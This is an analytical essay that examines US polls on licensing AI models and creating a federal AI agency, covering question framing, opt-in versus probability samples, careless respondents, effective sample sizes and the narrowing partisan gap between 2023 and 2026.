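Some framings give respondents little real choice. The Cicero Institute's *Voters Weigh in on AI and America's Future* introduces its poll results by saying that policymakers can foster innovation while addressing "targeted risks", or can "overregulate" and drive research and investment elsewhere. Few people would choose to overregulate, because the word means regulating too much. If a pollster offered voters these two options, their answers would reveal almost nothing about whether they want licensing or an agency.

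The placement of "even if" can affect the answers to a trade-off question. Change Research attached a drawback to stricter rules, which makes the majority it found for them more credible. Asking about faster development "even if" dangerous models reached the public would attach the drawback to the other side and probably produce a bigger majority for regulation. The fairest question gives each option a drawback and makes the two about equally vivid.

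### From AI rules to licenses and agencies

Most of these trade-off questions concern stricter rules, limits or caution in general. "Stricter rules" could mean anything from mandatory accident reporting to licensing, and respondents probably had different policies in mind. People who accept slower progress for the sake of some rules may not accept it for others.

Support for an agency that monitors, advises and enforces is fairly secure. The 2024 survey tested it against two real objections, and most people would find the agency's drawbacks hard to notice. But opponents of licensing could point to the delay every time a company announced a new model and then had to wait for permission, especially if a Chinese competitor released something similar in the meantime.

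The New Majority figures give a rough idea of the risk. If the China argument took 16 points off the 73 percent who preferred the AI Policy Institute's certification board to no regulation in January 2025, support would fall to 57 percent. The same loss would cut support for licenses, evaluations and audits in the institute's 2023 poll from 64 percent to 48. These are illustrations, not forecasts, because the questions, samples and years differ. But they show that a China argument of ordinary strength could decide whether licensing has majority support. Neither the certification question nor the license question included that argument.

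## Checking the sample, the sponsor and the strength of opinion

Even a carefully worded question gives a misleading result if respondents differ from the rest of the public or have no real opinion. Both problems could affect the polls on AI licensing and an AI agency, because most of them asked volunteers from online panels about institutions that don't exist yet.

### How pollsters found their respondents

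Monmouth's interviewers telephoned people at random in 2023. A cheaper method, which the Associated Press and NORC use for their joint polls, is to recruit a panel at random and survey its members repeatedly. AP-NORC (2026) reports that, for a July 2026 survey, NORC had drawn households at random from a list covering about 97 percent of the country and contacted them by mail, email, telephone or in person. About 25 percent of the households joined the panel, and about 30 percent of the members invited in July completed the survey. Nobody can volunteer for the panel, but the overall response rate was only 7.4 percent, so even a random sample can misrepresent the public if the few who answer differ from everyone else.

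Fox News picks registered voters at random from a national voter file, a database of nearly everyone registered to vote. This leaves out adults who aren't registered. In its May 2026 poll, 744 of the 1,002 respondents spoke to an interviewer by phone and 258 answered online after receiving a text (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026).

The AI Policy Institute and the Program for Public Consultation use opt-in panels. Both got respondents through Cint, a marketplace for such panels, and the Program also used the suppliers Dynata and Prodege. The Program's national survey in February 2026 had a response rate of 7.6 percent, which is similar to AP-NORC's but was measured among people who had already signed up to take surveys.

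Readers can't always tell which method a poll used from the name of the firm that ran it. SSRS, which ran the Vanderbilt poll in 2023, has a probability-based panel and probably used it for that poll. But for its 2025 election polls, SSRS combined that panel with opt-in respondents and interviews at voting places, according to its *State level findings 2025 voter polls*.

Sampling may affect the agency results considerably. Among people who took a side in 2023, support for an agency was at least 15 points higher in the two opt-in polls than in Monmouth's and Vanderbilt's, though differences in the questions may explain the gap. Pollsters don't seem to have asked a probability sample about an agency since then, so there is no good check on the Program's 80 percent from 2026.

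### Careless and false answers

Opt-in panels attract some people who click through surveys as fast as they can to collect the reward. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a study of 11,114 adults whom Pew Research Center surveyed in November 2024. The respondents came from Cint's marketplace, so the results are directly relevant to the AI polls.

Pew asked respondents about four things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9 percent said they had received payments in 2023 from a railroad agency that closed in 1920. Eighteen percent failed at least one of the four questions. Seven percent answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes-or-no questions. In an earlier Pew study, only 1 to 2 percent of people in probability panels did something similar.

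This habit inflates support for almost any proposal. In Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), 78 percent of bogus respondents approved of President Trump's performance and 84 percent approved of Obamacare.

The damage to a lopsided result is limited, though. Suppose a share *b* of the sample says yes to everything and the rest answer honestly. If the poll reports support of *s*, support among the honest respondents is

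$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

If 7 percent of respondents said yes to everything, excluding them would lower the Program's 80 percent support for an agency to 78 percent. If 18 percent did, the share who failed Pew's trap questions, support would fall to 76 percent. The same extreme assumption would lower the AI Policy Institute's 65 percent support for a formal safety review to 57 percent. Careless answers alone therefore can't explain these majorities.

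They do much more harm to estimates of rare opinions. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* discusses an opt-in poll that seemed to show widespread Holocaust denial among young Americans. When Pew asked its probability panel the question, very few young people denied the Holocaust.

Careless respondents also tend to choose whichever answer comes first. In Mercer's study, answers were on average 7 points more popular at the top of the list than at the bottom. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the published questionnaire for the June survey, lists the lighter approach before government oversight in every question that asks respondents to choose between them. If respondents saw that order, carelessness would have lowered support for oversight in those questions and raised it in the ones where "support" came first. But the two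 kinds of question gave similar results on testing and review, so the order probably didn't matter much.

Pollsters can screen for bogus respondents, but imperfectly. In Pew's test, trap questions cut the share of people saying yes to nearly everything from 7 percent to 1 percent, and the average order effect from 7 points to 3. The AI Policy Institute gives less weight to people who fail its attention checks but still counts their answers. Mercer warns that many attention checks miss most bogus respondents and confuse some honest ones.

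Matching opt-in respondents to a voter file made the errors slightly worse, mainly because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses. This finding doesn't apply to Fox, which selects the people it contacts from the voter file.

Results for young people need extra care, because bogus respondents often claim to be under 30 or Hispanic. Their near-random answers would pull support among the young towards 50 percent, which is the share of voters aged 18 to 34 who preferred required review in the AI Policy Institute's survey. But the age gap is probably real, since Fox's May poll also found one. In that poll, 66 percent of voters under 30 put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, compared with 88 percent of those 65 and over.

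A newer worry is that AI programs will answer surveys, though careless people are the better-documented problem for now. DCSS's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), a notice from a sociologists' society, summarizes a paper in which Sean Westwood built a program that could complete surveys by itself. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings are overstated. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a newer analysis found little sign of chatbots in survey data so far, but two of its authors work for the panel company Prolific.

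### Working out the margin of error

A simple random sample of 1,007 people has a margin of error of about 3.1 points. The AI Policy Institute reports 4.2 points for its June survey of that size, because weighting makes a sample less precise. The loss depends on how uneven the weights are. If *w* is the weight of each respondent, the sample is about as precise as a simple random sample of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

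people. With equal weights this is just the number of respondents.

In the June survey, 823 of the 1,006 people who answered the question said they had voted in 2024. That is 82 percent, but the AI Policy Institute weighted them up to 95 percent, so each nonvoter counted only about a quarter as much as each voter. This adjustment alone would cut the effective sample to about 900. The institute also had only 55 Hispanic respondents and roughly doubled their weight. With all the adjustments together, the stated margin of 4.2 points corresponds to

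$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.042}\right)^2\approx 545$$

people, where 0.98 is 1.96 times one half, for a result near 50 percent. The table gives the same calculation for the other main polls. The last column is approximate because pollsters round their margins.

| Poll | How the pollster found people | Interviews | Stated margin (points) | Equivalent simple random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Random telephone sample | 805 | 5.7 | 300 |
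| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September 2023 | SSRS, probably its probability panel | 1,006 | 3.5 | 780 |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Opt-in panels | 2,509 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Probability panel | 1,330 | 3.5 | 780 |
| Fox News, May 2026, via Balara | Voter file | 1,002 | 3 | 1,070 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Opt-in panels | 1,007 | 4.2 | 545 |
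| AP-NORC, July 2026 | Probability panel | 1,165 | 3.7 | 700 |

Fox's figure can't be right, because it is larger than the number of people Fox interviewed. The poll's 3-point margin evidently doesn't account for weighting, so the poll isn't actually more precise than AP-NORC's. The Program's small margin also doesn't account for any bias from using volunteers.

Comparisons between groups are much less certain than toplines. The June survey included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If about half of each party supports a policy, the margin of error on the difference between them is

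$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{362}+\frac{0.25}{339}}\approx 7.4\text{ points}$$

before weighting. If weighting costs as much precision within each party as in the whole sample, the margin grows to about 10 points. A party gap of 6 or 8 points in this survey could then be chance, and so could the lack of a gap. For AP-NORC's July survey, the stated margins of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans combine to about 8.

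The figures for the 55 Hispanic respondents are nearly useless. Their margin is 13 points before weighting and perhaps 18 after.

### Who paid

Groups that want AI regulation, including the AI Policy Institute, ControlAI and Encode Justice, paid for much of the polling most relevant to licensing. The Cicero Institute, which warns against overregulation, has published its own poll results. AI companies and their trade groups have an interest in showing that voters worry about excessive regulation, so their polls deserve the same suspicion.

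Universities and news organizations have less at stake in the result. The Program for Public Consultation and its partners say they don't advocate policies, although their project aims to find common ground between the parties. Sponsorship can also be mixed, as when the news outlet Transformer commissioned a poll from the AI Policy Institute in January 2025.

The AI Policy Institute's poll found a smaller preference for safety over speed than Fox's poll did on a similar question, whereas we would expect a larger one if the institute's sponsorship had inflated its results. Voters in the institute's poll preferred more active safety review to faster development by 50 points, while voters in Fox's poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation by 61 points.

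Support for keeping AI under human control was also similar. The institute's three statements drew 82 to 86 percent support, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports about 80 percent in the AP-NORC probability sample.

The pollsters differ more on international cooperation. The AI Policy Institute found about two-to-one support for shared safety standards, but Fox found voters split 51 to 49 between coordinating with other countries and acting independently. Fox's question offered independence as an attractive alternative, while the institute's compared the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety. Even with an honest sample, a sponsor can get the result it wants by choosing the question.

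The AI Policy Institute defends its work by publishing the full wording of its questions and the breakdown of the answers. It also points to a 2023 test in which YouGov asked some of the same questions and got similar results. The test suggests that the institute's results don't depend on its choice of panel supplier. But YouGov's panel is opt-in too, so both panels could share the same bias, and repeating a question word for word can't reveal whether its wording is slanted.

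Publishing the wording is the stronger defense, because readers can check the institute's other claims against it. The institute says it used balanced framing and no questions that push a position. Yet one statement said both that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure the risk is addressed. Eighty-four percent agreed, but people who were unsure of the risk and still wanted Congress to act could not say so. The question about required or voluntary review is more neutral, since it describes both policies plainly and favors neither.

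### How firm the opinions are

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, between 12 and 18 percent of respondents were unsure on each of the six questions about testing or reviewing models. That is fairly low for such a technical subject, but the institute didn't ask how strongly the others held their opinions. It did ask this about President Trump's performance, and 57 percent of respondents disapproved overall, with 48 percent disapproving strongly. The nearest equivalent on AI is a general question on which 34 percent were mostly concerned about its risks and 22 percent were somewhat concerned.

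Fox's May poll suggests stronger feelings. Forty percent of voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37 percent called it very urgent. However, the question didn't specify any regulations, and voters didn't have to rank AI against other issues.

AI ranks low when people have to choose among issues. In May 2026, 1 percent of likely voters in competitive House districts named AI as the most important priority for Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026). In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters an open-ended question about which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and fewer than 4 percent named AI. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though its importance had risen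 more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Brent Buchanan of the Republican polling firm Cygnal said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in the November elections, at 1 percent (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). Respondents still put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

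CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which over half of voters said data centers were a major factor. This is compatible with Buchanan, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. AI can also decide a vote when it is the only issue on the ballot, as when opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests. Those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or noise, so the results are weak evidence of opinion on licensing.

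People can hold strong opinions on issues they rank low. Few would name food inspection as their top issue, but many would be angry if it stopped. Still, a low ranking for AI means that a member of Congress who votes against an AI agency probably risks little at the next election, even if three-quarters of voters tell pollsters they want one.

### Opinions made up on the spot

Some people may have formed their support for an agency only when a pollster asked about it. Elsey and Moss warned of such "pseudo-opinions" in 2023. Most people have never had a reason to consider who should approve an AI model. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reported that 53 percent of voters in June said they rarely or never used AI. Daron Shaw, one of the network's pollsters, said attitudes on AI regulation "remain fluid".

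Even basic attitudes to AI depend on how the question is worded. Blue Rose Research found that 18 percent of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, while 44 percent were optimistic about its future development. Pessimism was almost the same, at 39 and 41 percent. Many people apparently had no settled view and leaned towards optimism when the wording made that easy.

Surveys that brief people first are the best reply to this objection. The 74 percent who favored an agency in the Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey at least knew what they were judging. But many of them, too, probably formed their opinion during the survey, from a briefing that the Program wrote. The result is better evidence of what voters would think after a fair debate than of what they think now.

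The AI Policy Institute's June survey offers some evidence that answers aren't arbitrary. Voters preferred a local data center with AI guardrails to a ban on data centers, by 47 percent to 38, and preferred the ban to a data center with no AI rules, by 57 to 21. Support for the ban differed by 19 points between the two questions, but the results fit a sensible ranking, with guardrails first, a ban second and no rules last. Consistent with that ranking, voters preferred guardrails to no rules by 73 to 6 when the institute compared the two directly. They may still have been expressing a general wish for rules, with no view on which institution should enforce them.

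A pollster could estimate how much of the support for an agency is lasting by asking the same people about it twice, a month or two apart. If 80 percent supported it each time but everyone made up a fresh answer, about 68 percent would give the same answer twice by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). The further the actual share rose above 68 percent, the more of the support would be lasting.

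## How Republicans and Democrats differ, and whether the gap has narrowed

Four national polls since 2023 report Democratic and Republican support for a federal AI agency. Taken at face value, they show the party gap (Democratic minus Republican support) shrinking from 34 points to 6. Figures are percentages except the gap, which is in points.

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
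|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | January 2023 | 70 | 36 | 34 |
| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator | September 2023 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
| Program for Public Consultation | February 2024 | 81 | 68 | 13 |
| Program for Public Consultation | February 2026 | 85 | 79 | 6 |

Republicans account for most of the change. Their support rose by 43 points across the four polls, while Democratic support rose by 15.

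Democrats had less room to rise, and any gap tends to shrink as both parties approach 100 percent. Odds are a fairer comparison in that situation. The odds of support are the number of people who favor the agency divided by the number who don't. Dividing the Democratic odds by the Republican odds gives, for the earliest and latest polls,

$$\frac{70/30}{36/64}\approx 4.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{85/15}{79/21}\approx 1.5$$

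The parties are therefore closer by this measure too, and the limit on how high support can go does not fully explain the change. But these polls used different questions, populations and methods, and only the last two come from the same pollster.

### How much the polls themselves changed

The 34-point starting figure is imprecise. Monmouth's sample was about as precise as a random sample of 300 people, and only 27 percent of its respondents called themselves Republicans. The margin of error on the gap is about 14 points, so the true gap in January 2023 could have been anywhere from about 20 to 48 points.

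Monmouth's question also compared the agency to the FDA, unlike Vanderbilt's. Between the two polls, support rose by 18 points among Republicans, 6 among Democrats and 3 among independents. Only the Republican change is clearly too large to be due to chance. Some Republicans may have disliked the comparison, perhaps because they associated the FDA with the government's response to the pandemic. If so, Monmouth's question made the partisan gap look wider than it would have looked without the comparison. Republicans may also have changed their minds between January and September.

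The partisan gap in the Vanderbilt poll grew from 21 points to 38 when the pollsters changed the question. They first proposed a team of government technology experts to help federal agencies with AI, which 86 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favored. They then asked the same people to choose between government experts and private contractors, and mentioned the objection that government is already too big. Support for government experts fell to 82 percent among Democrats and 44 percent among Republicans. Part of the growth in the gap may come from offering contractors as an alternative.

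In the Program's two polls, respondents read a warning about bureaucracy in 2024 and apparently no arguments in 2026. Leaving out the warning could by itself have narrowed the partisan gap.

The Program for Public Consultation's other AI proposals help to test this. The Program also asked about several of them in 2025, again with a briefing and arguments, and reported the results that August. Each cell gives Democratic support, then Republican support, with the party gap in brackets.

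| Proposal | 2024, with arguments | 2025, with arguments | 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI agency | 81, 68 (13) | – | 85, 79 (6) |
| Tests for AI programs that make important decisions | 88, 76 (12) | 81, 84 (−3) | 82, 78 (4) |
| Audits of such programs | 82, 74 (8) | 78, 82 (−4) | 77, 73 (4) |
| Disclosure of training data to the government | 81, 67 (14) | 76, 77 (−1) | – |
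| Labels on deepfakes | 85, 83 (2) | 81, 83 (−2) | 88, 89 (−1) |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 86, 83 (3) | 78, 83 (−5) | 83, 85 (−2) |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 84, 71 (13) | – | 82, 78 (4) |
| Treaty against fully autonomous weapons | 85, 77 (8) | 77, 75 (2) | 82, 81 (1) |

Democrats' support fell relative to Republicans' on all six proposals that the Program repeated in 2025, when respondents still read arguments for and against each one. After the Program switched to short questions without the arguments in 2026, Democrats' support rose relative to Republicans' on four of the five proposals it asked about again. Dropping the arguments is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller partisan gap on the agency.

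Other changes are harder to rule out. Between 2024 and 2025 the Program switched from surveying registered voters to surveying all adults, and from one supplier of online respondents, Precision Sample, to several others. People who aren't registered to vote probably have weaker ties to a party, so including them would tend to shrink the gap.

Chance could also account for much of the change on the agency. If each party made up about a third of both samples, the 7-point narrowing between 2024 and 2026 has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points. The gap also tends to shrink as support nears 100 percent. If the ratio between the parties' odds of support had stayed at its 2024 level, the gap would still have narrowed from 13 points to about 9 with Republican support at 79 percent.

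The gap on an agency has therefore probably narrowed, but the 7-point change between the Program for Public Consultation's own surveys is a better measure of how much than the 28-point change between Monmouth's poll and the latest one. In the Program's February 2026 survey, which found the 6-point gap on an agency, Democrats and Republicans were also 6 points apart on foreign aid for health and 10 points apart on staying in NATO. Politicians disagree far more sharply on both. Small gaps are unsurprising in this series because it covers policies that had bipartisan support in earlier surveys.

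### A Republican president

Republicans used to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than the need for regulation. Fox News surveyed 1,004 registered voters in April 2023, when Joe Biden was president. Seventy-one percent of Republicans said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but only 31 percent had a great deal or some confidence that it could do so properly. At least 40 percent therefore thought regulation was important but lacked that confidence. Among Democrats, 82 percent called regulation important and 50 percent were confident.

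Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 percent in 2024 to 61 percent in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54 to 74 percent. The reversal began soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively in March 2025. A larger share of Democrats, 54 percent, trusted the European Union to do so.

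Fox News (2026) repeated its confidence question in January 2026 and found 36 percent of voters confident, compared with 39 percent in 2023. The overall share changed little, but different people now seem to be confident. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, at 57 percent, and Republican men, at 55 percent, were among the few groups with a confident majority.

The change of president can't explain most of the apparent narrowing of the partisan gap over an agency, because the gap had already fallen from 34 points to 13 while Biden was in office. The change of president fits the shifts between 2024 and 2025 much better, when Republican support rose 8 to 10 points for tests, audits and disclosure, the three proposals that would let the government inspect companies' AI programs. Democratic support for them fell 4 to 7 points.

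However, confidence in the government and support for an agency are only loosely connected. Democrats' confidence fell sharply between 2024 and 2026, yet their support for an agency rose from 81 to 85 percent. Pew's 2026 survey and the Program's took place in the same month. If their samples are comparable, at least 40 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats favored an agency while having little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. Some may expect an agency to outlast the current administration, and others may want one because they think the government is doing badly.

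Partisans care who regulates AI. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight subjects, including the economy, immigration and drug prices. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats said better and 68 percent of Republicans said worse. Though large, each majority was that party's smallest on any of the eight subjects. An agency described as answering to the president would probably divide the parties more than the one in the Program's question.

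### Growing worry about AI

Pew's surveys are evidence against the idea that rising fear of AI overcame Republicans' usual dislike of new agencies, at least up to mid-2025. Between 2023 and June 2025, the share of Republicans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life fell from 59 to 50 percent, while the share of Democrats rose from 46 to 51 percent. If concern drove support for an agency, support should have grown more among Democrats, but it grew more among Republicans.

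Worry may have played a part more recently. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53 percent in February and March 2026 to 58 percent in June and July, while the share of Democrats rose from 77 to 80 percent. The overall increase could be chance, even though the center interviewed mostly the same people both times. It also came too late to explain the 79 percent of Republicans who favored an agency in the Program's national poll in February.

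It is harder to tell whether familiarity with AI has affected Republicans' views. At the time of Monmouth's poll, only 60 percent of adults had heard of products like ChatGPT, and some Republicans may have opposed an agency because they didn't see what it was for. But using AI doesn't seem to make people want more regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63 percent of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. Neither figure helps much to explain why Republicans in particular would have changed their minds.

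### Mixed signals from party leaders

Voters often take their views on unfamiliar policies from politicians they trust. Republican politicians have disagreed about AI. Josh Hawley proposed licensing developers in 2023, while the Program described the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as opposing regulation. The same month, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed the moratorium (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

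A Republican voter could therefore favor or oppose regulation without breaking with the party. Neither party has much of a reputation on AI, either. In a Navigator Research poll, probably from December 2025, 23 percent of respondents trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 25 percent trusted Republicans more, and a majority trusted neither or didn't know.

The Program began its 2025 survey days after the White House released the action plan, and 84 percent of Republicans still wanted AI programs to pass a government test. Most of them probably hadn't heard of the plan, so this doesn't show how they would react to a clear and repeated message from Trump. A pollster could test that by telling a random half of Republican respondents that Trump opposes an AI agency and comparing their answers with those of the other half. If the small gap between the parties depends on mixed signals, it could widen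 quickly once one party's leaders make opposition to an agency part of their platform.

### Regulation in general

General questions about regulating AI show no clear trend in the partisan gap. In polls from 2025 and 2026, it ranges from 24 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Eichen and colleagues ran the University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, which asked about strict regulation. In the Vanderbilt Unity Poll of 1,032 adults, Republicans were slightly more favorable to regulation than Democrats, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

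| Poll | Date | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | April 2023 | Federal regulation is very or somewhat important | 82 | 71 | 11 |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66 | 54 | 12 |
| Navigator Research | Probably December 2025 | There should be more regulation | 63 | 59 | 4 |
| Vanderbilt Unity Poll, via Axios | February 20–23, 2026 | In favor of regulating AI | 56 | 61 | −5 |
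| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026 | The government has done too little | 77 | 53 | 24 |
| Fox News, via Balara | May 15–18, 2026 | Protecting the public matters more than promoting innovation | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 2026 | The government has done too little | 80 | 58 | 22 |

Vanderbilt and Annenberg interviewed people at about the same time in early 2026, so the 29-point difference between the partisan gaps they found must come mainly from their questions and samples. Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done, which invited Democrats to criticize the Trump administration and Republicans to defend it. Thirty-eight percent of Republicans said the government had done about the right amount, compared with 13 percent of Democrats. Few people in either party wanted less regulation, with only 7 percent of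 Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats saying the government had done too much.

Vanderbilt's 5-point Republican lead is too small to treat as a real difference, but it is still a reason not to assume that Democrats always want more regulation of AI.

Eichen and colleagues wrote that Democrats and Republicans were "of one mind", although the two parties were 12 points apart in their data. They note that party had no significant effect once they accounted for other characteristics, including ideology. But conservatives are mostly Republicans and liberals mostly Democrats, so accounting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party difference. The result suggests that party predicts little beyond what ideology already predicts, and there could still be a real gap between Democratic and Republican voters.

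The parties can differ more on foreign policy. In Fox's May 2026 poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently. But Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to want the states to take the lead on regulation in Annenberg's early 2026 survey. Fifteen percent of each party did, and Republicans were more often unsure.

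### Two results for formal review in one survey

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey seems to give two different results for the same policy. USA TODAY reported that 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal review of advanced AI models before release. The institute's own report gives 64 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans, under a heading that calls partisan differences "negligible".

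Both pairs of figures are correct, but they differ because they come from different questions. The AI Policy Institute's crosstabs show that the newspaper used question 15, which mentioned the review of new drugs and made people choose between formal review and light-touch oversight. The report used question 12, which asked whether people supported or opposed formal review and mentioned that White House officials were considering it.

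The same pattern runs through the survey's other questions on testing and review.

| Policy | Format | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national security risks | Support or oppose | 56 | 65 | −9 |
| Formal safety review (question 12) | Support or oppose | 64 | 66 | −2 |
| Companies must run safety tests | Support or oppose | 72 | 72 | 0 |
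| Required review, against voluntary review | Forced choice | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Formal review, against light-touch oversight (question 15) | Forced choice | 76 | 64 | 12 |
| More active review, against helping companies develop AI quickly | Forced choice | 74 | 62 | 12 |

Democratic support varied more than Republican support. It ranged from 56 to 76 percent across the six questions, while Republican support stayed between 62 and 66 percent on five of them. Democratic support was 12 points higher on question 15 than on question 12. The same people answered both questions, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

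The mention of the White House in question 12 may have discouraged Democrats from supporting review, since 94 percent of them disapproved of Trump's performance. The question on national security testing also described the current government's work, and 28 percent of Democrats opposed that testing, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. But the question on active review also mentioned the executive branch, and Democrats favored review by a wide margin. The answer choices probably mattered too. A Democrat who distrusts both the Trump administration and AI companies can oppose review in a support-or-oppose question, but will often choose it when the alternative leaves more to the companies.

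Each gap in the table has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of them could be due to chance on their own. Their consistency is more informative. Democrats led by at least 8 points on all three forced-choice questions but did not lead on any of the support-or-oppose questions.

The AI Policy Institute also says that the widest party gap in the survey was 11 points, on export controls, which more Republicans supported. But in its crosstabs, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful AI over no regulation, a gap of 17 points. The institute's report also gives a 14-point gap on banning local data centers that would have no AI-specific rules.

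The size of the gap also depends on how a pollster groups people. On question 15, it was 16 points between 2024 Harris and Trump voters, but 12 points between self-described Democrats and Republicans. Someone could stress division by citing the 16-point gap or agreement by citing question 12.

### Competitive states and districts

Majorities of both parties favored a new agency in all 39 competitive states and House districts that the Program surveyed in summer 2026. Support ranged from 66 to 85 percent among Republicans and from 76 to 89 percent among Democrats.

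These ranges don't show the party gap in any one state or district, because the lowest Republican and lowest Democratic figures may come from different places. The smallest samples have perhaps 150 Republicans, so chance alone could spread the Republican results over 15 points or more.

Congressional districts differ less than the parties do because each district includes voters from both parties. In the Program's 2024 survey, 71 percent of voters in the most Republican districts favored an agency, compared with 75 percent in the most Democratic ones. That 4-point gap was much smaller than the 13-point gap between Republican and Democratic voters in the same survey.
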